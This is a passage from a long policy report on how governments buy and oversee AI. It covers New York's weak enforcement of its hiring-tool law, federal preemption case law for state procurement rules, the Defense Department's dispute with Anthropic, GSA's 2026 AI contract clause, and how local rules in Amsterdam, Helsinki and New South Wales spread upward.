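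The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. State auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of firms with published audits. The city had therefore reviewed only firms that had published audits, and had reviewed them poorly.

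The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving a complaint, citing limited resources, and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, such evidence would be hard to find unless the department looked for violations itself.

The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. In August 2026 the comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2023 audit. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory, and that agencies reported their own tools and could treat risk assessments as voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not yet written requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. A new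 Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June and should take over some of this work. City Hall had budgeted six positions for it but announced nothing further.

Most states have the same shortage. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed AI officials in 33 states and territories. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported the results on November 17.

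| What the AI officials reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The state has AI policies or guidance | 97% |
| Agencies can submit proposed uses for review | 83% |
| The official's remit covers all executive agencies | 72% |
| The official can enforce AI policies | Just over half |
| The official can set AI policies alone | 44% |
| The state has no dedicated AI budget | 56% |
| Too few staff is one of the biggest challenges | 75% |

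If 83 percent have a review process and only slightly more than half can enforce the policies, the official in at least roughly three in ten of these states reviews proposals without the power to enforce the result, though another office may hold that power in some of them. The respondents were describing their own jobs, so they had reason to stress a lack of money and authority. Still, the pattern matches the New York audits, and NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) found that most state privacy officers, who often help review AI purchases, also lack dedicated funding, clear authority and enough staff.

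In June 2026, New York State's technology office dropped a requirement that certain agencies, including the Labor Department, conduct their risk assessments jointly with it. Those agencies now do the assessments largely on their own.

### What a weak document is good for

Defenders of these rules can reply that a form nobody reads today may be useful later. The comptroller's audit of New York City supports this argument. State auditors found 17 potential violations because employers had posted their audits, however flawed, and two outside groups had collected them. California's false report of zero also gave reporters and researchers an official statement to compare with the evidence, and the state's next inventory was more accurate.

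Even an unimpressive inventory entry can help someone challenge a decision. According to California's 2026 inventory, people with the highest risk score on one prison tool cannot join certain reentry programs, and the corrections department cannot change automated scores. A prisoner who wants to appeal must write to the county that supplied the criminal record. A lawyer could cite the entry in court as the state's own description of the process. A student flagged by Turnitin could likewise quote the university's note on false positives.

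A government can lose the use of a system because it lacks such records. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let teachers go to trial because they had no way to verify the secret algorithm that scored their work. The district then settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not check. The case gives agencies a reason to demand documents before they buy.

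Ending a contract also requires a record. Missing answers on California's bidder form may void a contract, so a vendor that hides its use of generative AI gives the state grounds to end the deal. Canada's directive goes further for proprietary software by requiring departments to keep the right to test the system, and to let outside experts test it, for an audit or a court case. This lets a buyer compare a vendor's answers with how the product behaves.

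But writers are less willing to include information that a future opponent could use. Employers in New York that publish a poor impact ratio give evidence to anyone who sues them for discrimination, and the maximum fine for not publishing, $1,500 per violation per day, may cost less than a lawsuit. Edelman's research also suggests that a judge may accept a completed form as proof that the agency acted fairly. A weak document therefore helps outsiders most when it contains specific facts they can test, such as a list of systems or a selection rate, while a general assurance that staff "monitor for bias" mainly protects the agency.

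### Assessments that changed a decision

Public cases in which an assessment stopped or changed a purchase are rare, partly because agencies seldom announce that they have rejected a product. The two clearest come from Johnson and colleagues' interviews: the IT director who rejected a vendor because its performance data was secret, and the city that limited its use of drones after the maker explained when they were inaccurate. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs to comply with Local Law 144.

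California's inventory contains a less certain case, a customized chatbot that one campus of the state university was developing to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The campus dropped the project in October 2025. The inventory classifies the tool as high-risk but gives no reason for ending it, so cost or poor results are as plausible an explanation as a review.

Three conditions recur in the clear cases. The reviewer wanted specific information, such as an accuracy figure or the conditions in which a drone fails. The answer, or the refusal to give one, came before the organization depended on the tool. And whoever received it could act on it by refusing the purchase or limiting the use. As far as the public record shows, New York's assessment of Eightfold met none of these conditions. The Labor Department already had the platform under contract, and it disclosed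 neither its questions nor any resulting change.

When the conditions are missing, a lawsuit can sometimes have the same effect. Britain's Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications and defended it by saying that it only allocated cases and did not decide them, a scope argument much like those of New York's employers. Campaigners challenged it in court, and in August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool and review it. *When is a decision automated* notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

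## How far federal law lets states set terms for AI vendors

A vendor can sue to overturn a state or city purchasing rule, and its main argument would usually be preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. Congress can write preemption into a statute. Courts can also infer it, either because Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left states no room, or because the state law conflicts with the federal one. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

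Under the market-participant doctrine, a state has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine for cases about the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), for example, the Court let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant serve the state's own residents first during a shortage. The doctrine gives states less protection against federal preemption, because a state can regulate through the way it spends its own money.

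### Four rulings on buying and regulating

Wisconsin barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had three court-confirmed violations of federal labor law within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the state argued that it was merely choosing its suppliers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the state wanted to deter violations in general, whether or not they affected the goods it bought. Congress had given the National Labor Relations Board the job of enforcing federal labor law, and Wisconsin was adding a penalty of its own.

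A Massachusetts water authority, under a court order to clean up Boston Harbor, required every contractor on the project to accept an agreement with the construction unions that ruled out strikes for ten years. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the requirement in *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993). Private owners of large construction projects make similar agreements, and the authority wanted this project finished without interruption. It was not trying to change how the contractors behaved on other jobs.

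In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that federal sanctions on Burma, now Myanmar, displaced a Massachusetts purchasing law. The 1996 state law put companies that did business in Burma on a restricted list. A listed company could generally win a state contract only if every other bid was more than 10 percent higher. Three months after the state law passed, Congress passed its own sanctions, which covered fewer companies and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court reasoned that the president would have less to offer Burma's rulers in negotiations if Massachusetts kept punishing companies whatever Washington decided.

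The last case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), concerned a California law that barred employers that received state grants, or more than $10,000 a year from a state program, from spending that money to encourage or discourage union organizing. Employers had to certify that they complied and keep records to prove it. The Court struck down these provisions by seven votes to two. The majority found that California was pursuing a labor policy rather than trying to buy efficiently, and that Congress had meant to leave employers free to speak about unions.

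Lower courts have drawn two tests from *Gould* and the Boston Harbor case, and a federal appeals court set them out in *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999). The first is whether the government is acting as a private buyer would to get what it needs. The second is whether the rule is narrow enough to show that it solves a particular purchasing problem instead of promoting a general policy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, protects a rule that passes either test.

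The Ninth Circuit also defines a government's interests as a buyer broadly. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007), it let a regional agency in southern California require state and local governments to buy cleaner vehicles, even though the federal Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. The judges reasoned that private buyers also care about more than price.

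### Three terms for an AI vendor

Suppose a state wants to buy a transcription service and is considering three terms.

| Type of term | Example | Nearest ruling | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on the product | The vendor must delete the state's recordings | Boston Harbor, upheld | Safest |
| Certification about conduct elsewhere | The vendor must attest that it prevents misuse by all its customers | *Brown*, struck down | Depends on how far the certificate reaches beyond the contract |
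| Refusal to deal after a judgment | The state excludes the vendor because a court found that it had illegally recorded people in another state | *Gould*, struck down | Riskiest, especially if a federal agency already enforces the law that the vendor broke |

The deletion term is the safest because it passes both tests. A bank or hospital might demand the same thing, and the term affects only the state's own recordings. It would probably survive even a broad federal ban on state AI laws, unless Congress made clear that the ban covered states' own purchases.

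The other two terms are less risky today than they appear in the table. All four rulings depended on a federal statute, three on the labor law and one on the Burma sanctions. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so a vendor challenging either term would have to find a conflict with an older law. If Congress passes one that restricts state AI laws, the differences between the terms will matter much more.

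The certifications that California is considering under Executive Order N-5-26 are of the second type. The order refers to policies that prevent misuse of companies' "technologies," without limiting this to what they sell to the state. The law firm Wiley notes in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) that the directive isn't limited to AI vendors either. A challenger would also quote the preamble, which describes procurement as a way to "shape market behavior," as evidence that California is regulating.

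California would have good grounds to reply that a developer usually sells one model to all its customers, so its general safeguards also affect the copy the state uses. That argument works well for bias testing and security, but poorly for a company's stance on voting rights.

Even without a federal AI law, the First Amendment limits what a state can require vendors to certify. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not require health groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive AIDS funding, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded program. A vendor could raise the same objection if a state required it to endorse the state's view of harmful bias. Its case would be weaker if the state required it to certify only facts about the product.

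N-5-26 proposes excluding companies that courts have found to violate privacy or civil liberties. This closely resembles Wisconsin's ban, which also relied on court-enforced findings. But Wisconsin lost because Congress had reserved enforcement of labor law for a federal board, and many privacy and civil rights laws have no such restriction. The federal ban on job discrimination, for example, expressly leaves room for state laws.

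California could defend excluding a transcription company that had leaked its customers' recordings, because private buyers check suppliers' records too. Its defense would be stronger if the company could return after fixing the problem. The state would find it harder to justify a lasting ban over a violation unrelated to anything it buys.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill exempted purchasing rules only if their main purpose and effect was to streamline procedures in a way that helped AI adoption. A rule requiring vendors to disclose their training data would probably not have qualified. To keep such a rule, states would have had to argue that setting terms for their own purchases was not regulation. In July the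 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that Congress again failed to pass a moratorium that autumn and that members of both parties and some governors had objected. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House). It told two presidential advisers to draft a law that would override state AI laws in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The draft was not to override "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centers, or "State government procurement and use of AI."

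This exemption gives states limited protection because it restricts only what the advisers may propose. The parts of the order that already affect states have no such exception. The attorney general's task force may challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and a state with a law on that list can lose certain federal broadband funds. The department must look in particular for laws that require models to alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally, so a purchasing rule on bias or disclosure could be listed. The words "otherwise lawful" also exclude from the exemption any purchasing rule that would fail under *Gould*.

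The White House kept the exemption in the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. It asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and bar states from regulating AI development. States would still control their own use of AI, including through procurement.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most purchasing rules concern how an agency uses a product, so the draft should not override them. A certification about how a developer trains its models would be harder to classify.

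In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Neither draft had become law by early December, and the November elections had changed their prospects. Democrats won the House and the Senate and will take control in January 2027. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) described the result as upending Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the party was preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers.

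Congress now looks unlikely to preempt state law broadly without setting federal rules in return. A deal that pairs the two remains possible, because a Democrat co-wrote the June draft and some Democrats may accept a single national standard if it is strict enough. The president can veto any bill that leaves states freer than the administration wants. The new Congress could therefore leave the law as it is for some time, with the executive order's threats still in force.

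### Whether the exemption steers states toward purchasing

The exemption gives states a reason to move from general regulation toward purchasing rules. A legislature that expects Congress to override its law on private companies can put similar requirements into state contracts instead.

There is little sign so far that the threat of federal preemption is moving states from general AI laws to purchasing rules. States were still passing general AI laws in the first half of 2026. California moved in the opposite direction, from an executive order on purchasing (N-5-26) in March to proposals for regulating developers in September. The order came out within weeks of the White House framework, but the Governor's Office presented it as a response to the federal government's weaker contracting standards. Oregon's Governor Kotek chose purchasing in September because it was within a governor's power,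 which would have been true without any federal exemption.

A rising share of purchasing rules among new AI laws would not be enough to show that states are shifting from general laws to purchasing rules. If states pass 40 general laws and 10 purchasing laws one year, then 15 and 10 the next, the purchasing share doubles from 20 to 40 percent with no increase in purchasing laws. Individual bills would provide better evidence. For instance, a sponsor might withdraw a bill on private companies after a federal threat and reintroduce it with the same safeguards, limited to state contracts. Drafts, hearings and interviews could show whether the exemption for state purchasing was the reason.

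Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, quotes the lawyer David Stauss, who says the Trump administration helped kill AI bills in states such as Utah and Florida. Researchers could check whether those states then adopted stricter purchasing terms. Florida's order for a food-benefits tool required few safeguards, which gives some reason to doubt that Florida did.

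Researchers could also compare states that have a lot of broadband money at stake with similar states that have little. The executive order reached every state at once, so a national trend alone could not isolate its effect. The change of Congress in 2027 offers another test. If fear of preemption was pushing states toward purchasing rules, that push should then weaken, at least in states that worried more about Congress than about losing grants.

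States that switch from regulating AI companies to setting contract terms may also weaken their legal position. If legislators say openly that they are using contracts to reach companies they can no longer regulate, researchers would have evidence of the switch, but a vendor's lawyers could use the same statements against the state.

### California's response to federal blacklisting

N-5-26 also covers the reverse case, where the federal government excludes a vendor that a state may want to use. Its second clause requires the state's chief information security officer to review the decision whenever the federal government newly labels a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer considers the label improper, the state's technology and purchasing departments must issue guidance so that agencies can still easily buy from the company. The clause sets no deadline, and it also lets the officer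 review other federal purchasing changes.

The order names no company, but it came a month after the Department of Defense broke with Anthropic, and Wiley cites that dispute as part of the background. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

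On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases.

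Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on August 27, after blocking the government's actions in March. She ruled that the actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, that the company had no chance to respond beforehand, and that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but found that it had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work.

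This distinction resembles the one in *Gould*, but Lin relied on the Constitution and procurement law because preemption does not apply to the federal government's own purchases. The First Amendment also binds states, so a state that excluded an AI company for criticizing its governor could lose on the same ground. N-5-26 reduces that risk by basing exclusion on a court's findings instead of officials' opinions.

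The department won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that the designation under the second statute was lawful. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

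On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

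Neither designation stopped California from buying Claude, because both applied to federal purchasing. The clause mainly discourages state buyers from treating a federal designation as a reason to reject a company. Read literally, it may not cover Anthropic, whose designations were several weeks old when Newsom signed the order. The power to review other federal purchasing changes might cover it.

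Preemption is little threat to the clause for now, because a state agency that buys Claude with state money breaks no federal rule about what federal agencies may buy. But federal rules already forbid states to spend federal grants on certain telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. If the federal government lawfully added an AI company to such a rule, guidance from California could not make that company's products eligible for federal funds.

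## Influence on federal and international rules

California wrote its clause on supply-chain labels in response to a federal decision. The third claim about the patchwork concerns the reverse, upward spread, in which a higher level of government adopts a rule that a lower one tried first.

### Snowballs and pressure valves

A local rule can make action by a higher government more or less likely. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested both possibilities on antismoking laws. State legislators may see from a city's restrictions that a policy is popular and workable, and restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town may ask for the same rule statewide. Each local law then makes a state law more likely, which Shipan and Volden call a snowball effect. But campaigners who win a local law may be satisfied and stop pressing the state, which they call a pressure valve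 effect.

The study covered laws on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs in all fifty states from 1975 to 2000. The event-history analysis used 2,256 observations, with each type of law counted separately. The main variable was the share of a state's population living in larger cities that already had the law.

On its own, local coverage had no significant effect (a coefficient of −0.68 with a standard error of 0.96). Either cities did not matter, or the two effects were canceling each other out. To find out, Shipan and Volden let the effect of local coverage vary with how professional a state's legislature was, using an index of pay, staff and session length on which the US Congress would score 1:

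effect of local coverage on the log odds of a state law = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

The effect of local coverage on the odds of a state law is zero at a score of 0.32. Ten more percentage points of coverage lower the odds by about 27 percent at a score of 0.1 and raise them by about 47 percent at 0.6. Just over half the states had scores low enough for the pressure-valve effect to dominate, and about a third fell in a middle range where neither effect clearly dominated. The same contrast appears for restaurant laws when legislators' salaries, in 2000 dollars, replace the index.

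| Legislators' salary | Yearly chance of a state law with no local coverage | With half the population covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Lobbies mattered in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. In the separate models, the result was significant only for cigarette sales. A 10-percentage-point increase in local coverage lowered the odds of a state law by 56 percent where health groups were not among the state's 20 most influential lobbies, and raised the odds by 16 percent where health groups were in the top ten.

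AI purchasing rules lack some of what drove these results. A city's AI purchasing rule does little to protect people from a tool that a state agency buys, so it should barely reduce demand for a state rule. It also does not put local businesses at a disadvantage that a statewide rule would remove, although vendors tired of filling in different forms may want a common one. The main remaining force is learning, which requires time and staff. Federal officials have more of both than most states, so they should be well placed to learn from state and city rules. But Shipan and Volden studied legislatures, and the main federal rules on buying AI since 2024 have come from the executive branch.

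### Four signs of influence

A state rule can have influenced a federal rule only if it came first, but both could also be responses to the same event, with the state acting sooner. Copied wording is much stronger evidence, unless both texts took it from a third. An explicit citation is direct evidence, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against influence for federal rules than for school guidance, because federal lawyers have to cite the federal statutes and orders that give them authority and rarely have a reason to mention a state form. People who worked on both texts could have carried an idea from one to the other, and this evidence is most convincing when the wording is also similar.

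### Federal purchasing rules from 2024 to 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for federal agencies through memoranda. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, turns some of those rules into contract terms.

| Date | Rule | Main demands | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | Impact assessments, testing and monitoring for AI that affects rights or safety | President Biden's 2023 order and federal statutes |
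| September 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-18 | Contract terms on privacy, data, performance and incidents | The same order and a 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Assessments, testing and monitoring for "high-impact" AI | President Trump's January 2025 order and federal statutes |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Control over agency data, easier switching between vendors, a preference for American AI | The same order and federal statutes |
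| December 2025 | OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with documentation from vendors | President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" |
| October 2026 | GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Protection of government data in language models, and notice of problems | OMB memoranda, revised after public comment |

The two 2024 memoranda are no longer in force. M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025, and OMB replaced it less than two weeks later. M-25-21 merged Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one, "high-impact." The new administration dropped much of the material on equity but kept the impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. The December 2025 guidance added two "Unbiased AI Principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies could largely comply by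 asking for documents that developers already publish, such as model cards and acceptable use policies.

GSA published its first draft clause on March 6, 2026, and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Under the March draft, an AI system could not refuse a request because of its vendor's own policies. GSA dropped that term in June, according to Wiley (*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*). Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the unbiased AI principles and to limits on open-source AI (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

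Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that GSA announced the final clause on September 28, effective October 19. The clause covers contracts in which the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar tool that handles government data, but not a contractor's internal use of AI. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the contractor's main duties, which are to use best efforts to check its subcontractors and to tell the government within 72 hours of a material violation. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including the click-through agreements that often come with software.

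The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and indicate uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and may suspend the model at any time. Vendors have seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs worse.

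A vendor could probably meet the "reasonable efforts" standard and also certify to California that it tests for harmful bias, so the federal and California requirements are now less likely to conflict than they were under the drafts. They could still conflict over testing, because GSA decides what counts as bias when it runs the tests.

### Whether any of it came from states or cities

The timing counts against the idea that state rules shaped federal ones. President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, seventeen months before Vermont passed its inventory law. OMB published the draft of M-24-10 on November 1, 2023, less than five months after Connecticut's assessment law and less than two months after California's order.

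OMB's memorandum M-24-18 is the federal rule most likely to have been influenced by states and cities. It came out six months after the GovAI Coalition published its templates, and both cover vendor documentation, bias, incidents and performance. In spring 2024, OMB had also asked the public for ideas on buying AI. But the 2022 statute had already required OMB to address privacy, civil rights and data security in AI contracts, so the memorandum would probably have covered most of the same subjects without the coalition. The memorandum's stated basis doesn't mention any city or state. Even if there was some influence, OMB withdrew the memorandum a few months later.

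The origins of the GSA clause are easier to trace. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cites M-25-22 for its definition of American AI and a federal statute for its definition of an AI system. GSA (2026) says in its memo on the regulatory overhaul that it may add language where executive orders or OMB memoranda require it. A federal event probably prompted the draft too. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, and its term against refusals addressed the same kind of dispute.

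Some parts of the final clause do resemble state or city rules, but each has a closer source.

| Part of the final clause | Similar state or city rule | Closer source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days' notice of harmful changes to a model | The GovAI Coalition's duty to keep FactSheets current | M-25-22, which asks for notice of new AI features |
| 72 hours to report a material violation | Oregon's 24-hour notice of data breaches | The Defense Department's older 72-hour rule for cyber incidents |
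| Reasonable efforts toward factual answers | No close match | The July 2025 order and December 2025 guidance |
| Definition of open-source components | No close match | NIST's catalog of security controls |
| Protection for records that reveal how the government works | No close match | A proposal by a law professor |

The last row is a good example of documented influence. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed a test for such records at GSA's listening session in July, and the final clause contains a similar one. Nvidia argued in a written comment that obligations should "follow the data," and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. In both cases, the public record names the person or company that proposed the idea, and the draft later changed in that direction. No comparable record links a change in the draft to a state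 or city.

States may have had little part in the drafting. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA invited industry associations, companies, academics and individual practitioners to the session. State officials could still have sent written comments. GSA received more than 75 over the summer, and reading them all might reveal a state contribution that the press missed.

Federal agencies have also not been well organized to learn from AI purchases, even their own, so they are unlikely to be studying the contract terms used in San José. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including GSA. M-25-22 called for a shared online repository of knowledge about buying AI, but officials at all four agencies told the auditors they were not ready to contribute, because their policies did not require them to collect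 lessons. All four agreed to change this.

State bans on named products may have added pressure on Congress, but the idea was already circulating in Washington. Congress barred TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, a month after South Dakota barred it from state devices. But the Army had banned the app from its phones in 2019, and the Senate had passed a bill for a wider federal ban in 2020. The Navy warned its members against DeepSeek's chatbot a week before Governor Abbott banned it in Texas.

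### Federal text in local templates

There is much stronger evidence of federal influence on states and cities. The GovAI Coalition's 2024 guide describes its templates as "intentionally aligned" with Biden's order, OMB's draft memorandum and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The coalition's incident response plan also draws on NIST's handbook for computer security incidents. The coalition presents this as part of its purpose of turning regulators' frameworks into fill-in-the-blank documents that even the smallest towns can use.

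This evidence easily passes two of the four tests, because the federal draft came out in the same month as the coalition's first call, four months before the templates, and the coalition names its sources. The evidence does not show how much text the templates share with the federal documents, and an organization has reasons to advertise its agreement with national standards. But Maryland's borrowed terms for high-risk AI, Connecticut's definition from a defense act, and the references to NIST in California, Oregon and Washington State also suggest federal influence on state rules.

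A city that adopted the coalition's 2024 templates unchanged still has a policy aligned with a memorandum that OMB withdrew in 2025. Its rules may therefore contain federal ideas that the government has since dropped, and a researcher who compared only current texts could mistake those ideas for the city's own.

The coalition also wants to influence national and international AI policy. The same guide promises local agencies a "united voice" and lists working with national governments and international organizations among the coalition's goals. Neither the stated basis for the memoranda nor the published history of the GSA clause shows that this work has changed a federal rule.

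The federal government influences states most when it attaches conditions to funding. In the smoking study, the odds that a state would restrict out-of-package cigarette sales tripled after 1992, when Congress threatened to withhold grants from states that failed to curb sales to minors. No equivalent grant condition requires states to adopt AI purchasing rules. States have mostly borrowed federal text because it was available and looked authoritative.

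Federal terms could also spread through contracts. GSA planned to add its clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, which state and local governments can also use to buy information technology. A city that does so might receive some of the federal terms without adopting any rule, although GSA wrote them to protect federal data.

National debate can affect state laws even when Congress passes nothing. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* describes a study by McCann, Shipan and Volden, which found that national discussion of smoking made a state law on it less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would deal with the problem. If debate over a national AI law has had the same effect, some states have not adopted rules they otherwise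 would have, and a list of adopted rules cannot show this.

### Amsterdam's clauses and Europe's

Amsterdam is the clearest example of upward spread. From 2018 the city worked with the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken on standard purchasing terms for algorithmic systems. The terms separate three things a supplier may have to provide. Procedural transparency covers a system's purpose, the data it uses and the choices behind it. Technical transparency covers the code and the model, which the city needs mainly for audits. Explainability means helping the city tell a resident why the system produced a particular result. This separation let the city request the information residents need without making a supplier publish its source code.

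In 2023 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI, which it revised in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The clauses pass all four tests for influence. Amsterdam's terms came first, and the EU clauses cite them as a starting point. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at Pels Rijcken, worked on both. Like Amsterdam's terms, the EU clauses require the supplier to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate with audits.

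However, the European drafters changed a great deal. They organized the version for high-risk systems around the AI Act's requirements, such as risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, which came from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The finished clauses therefore combine Amsterdam's contract with an EU regulation. They are voluntary, so a public buyer in Spain or Poland can use, change or ignore them. Their publication is evidence that Amsterdam influenced a European text, but not that it changed how other governments buy AI.

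### Registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki worked with the Finnish company Saidot to develop public registers of the algorithms they used, and launched them in September 2020. Each entry described a system's purpose, data and human oversight in language meant for residents. Several other European cities, including Barcelona and Rotterdam, later agreed on a common format that built on the two registers.

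The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after Amsterdam had opened its own and worked with other Dutch governments on a common way to describe algorithms. This is consistent with Amsterdam influencing the national government, but a nationwide scandal is a strong rival explanation. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. Members of parliament then pressed for a register. The scandal best explains why the country wanted one, and Amsterdam's example probably influenced what officials thought it should look like.

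Helsinki's influence on Finland's national rules is much harder to find. Finnish legislation of 2023 required public authorities to document and publish their decisions to automate administrative processes, but it did not create a national version of the city's register. The register that the other city launched on the same day had a national successor within about two years. This difference fits the scandal explanation better than the idea that a good local register spreads on its own.

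The EU's AI Act also requires public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in a European database. Amsterdam and Helsinki had set up their registers before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but other public lists also came before the proposal. France, for example, had required public bodies to publish the rules behind their main algorithms since 2016. The two cities may have influenced the EU requirement, but the timing is only weak evidence that they did.

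### New South Wales and Australia's framework

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, required its agencies to use an AI assurance framework from March 2022. Project teams completed a questionnaire on benefits, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and sent large projects to a review committee. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory ministers for data and digital matters agreed on a *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*.

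New South Wales had the earlier framework, its ministers sat on the body that approved the national one, and the state believes its work informed it. Comparing the wording gives weaker evidence of influence. The national framework is a set of recommended practices, not a questionnaire, and it follows the eight ethics principles that the federal government published in 2019, whereas New South Wales had its own five. The state's influence is more plausible on the idea that governments should check AI projects in a structured way before and during use.

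Australia's ministers agreed on the framework partly by leaving out the demanding parts of the New South Wales version, such as compulsory review of large projects. Each government also remained free to decide how to apply the framework.

### Why the path is clearer abroad

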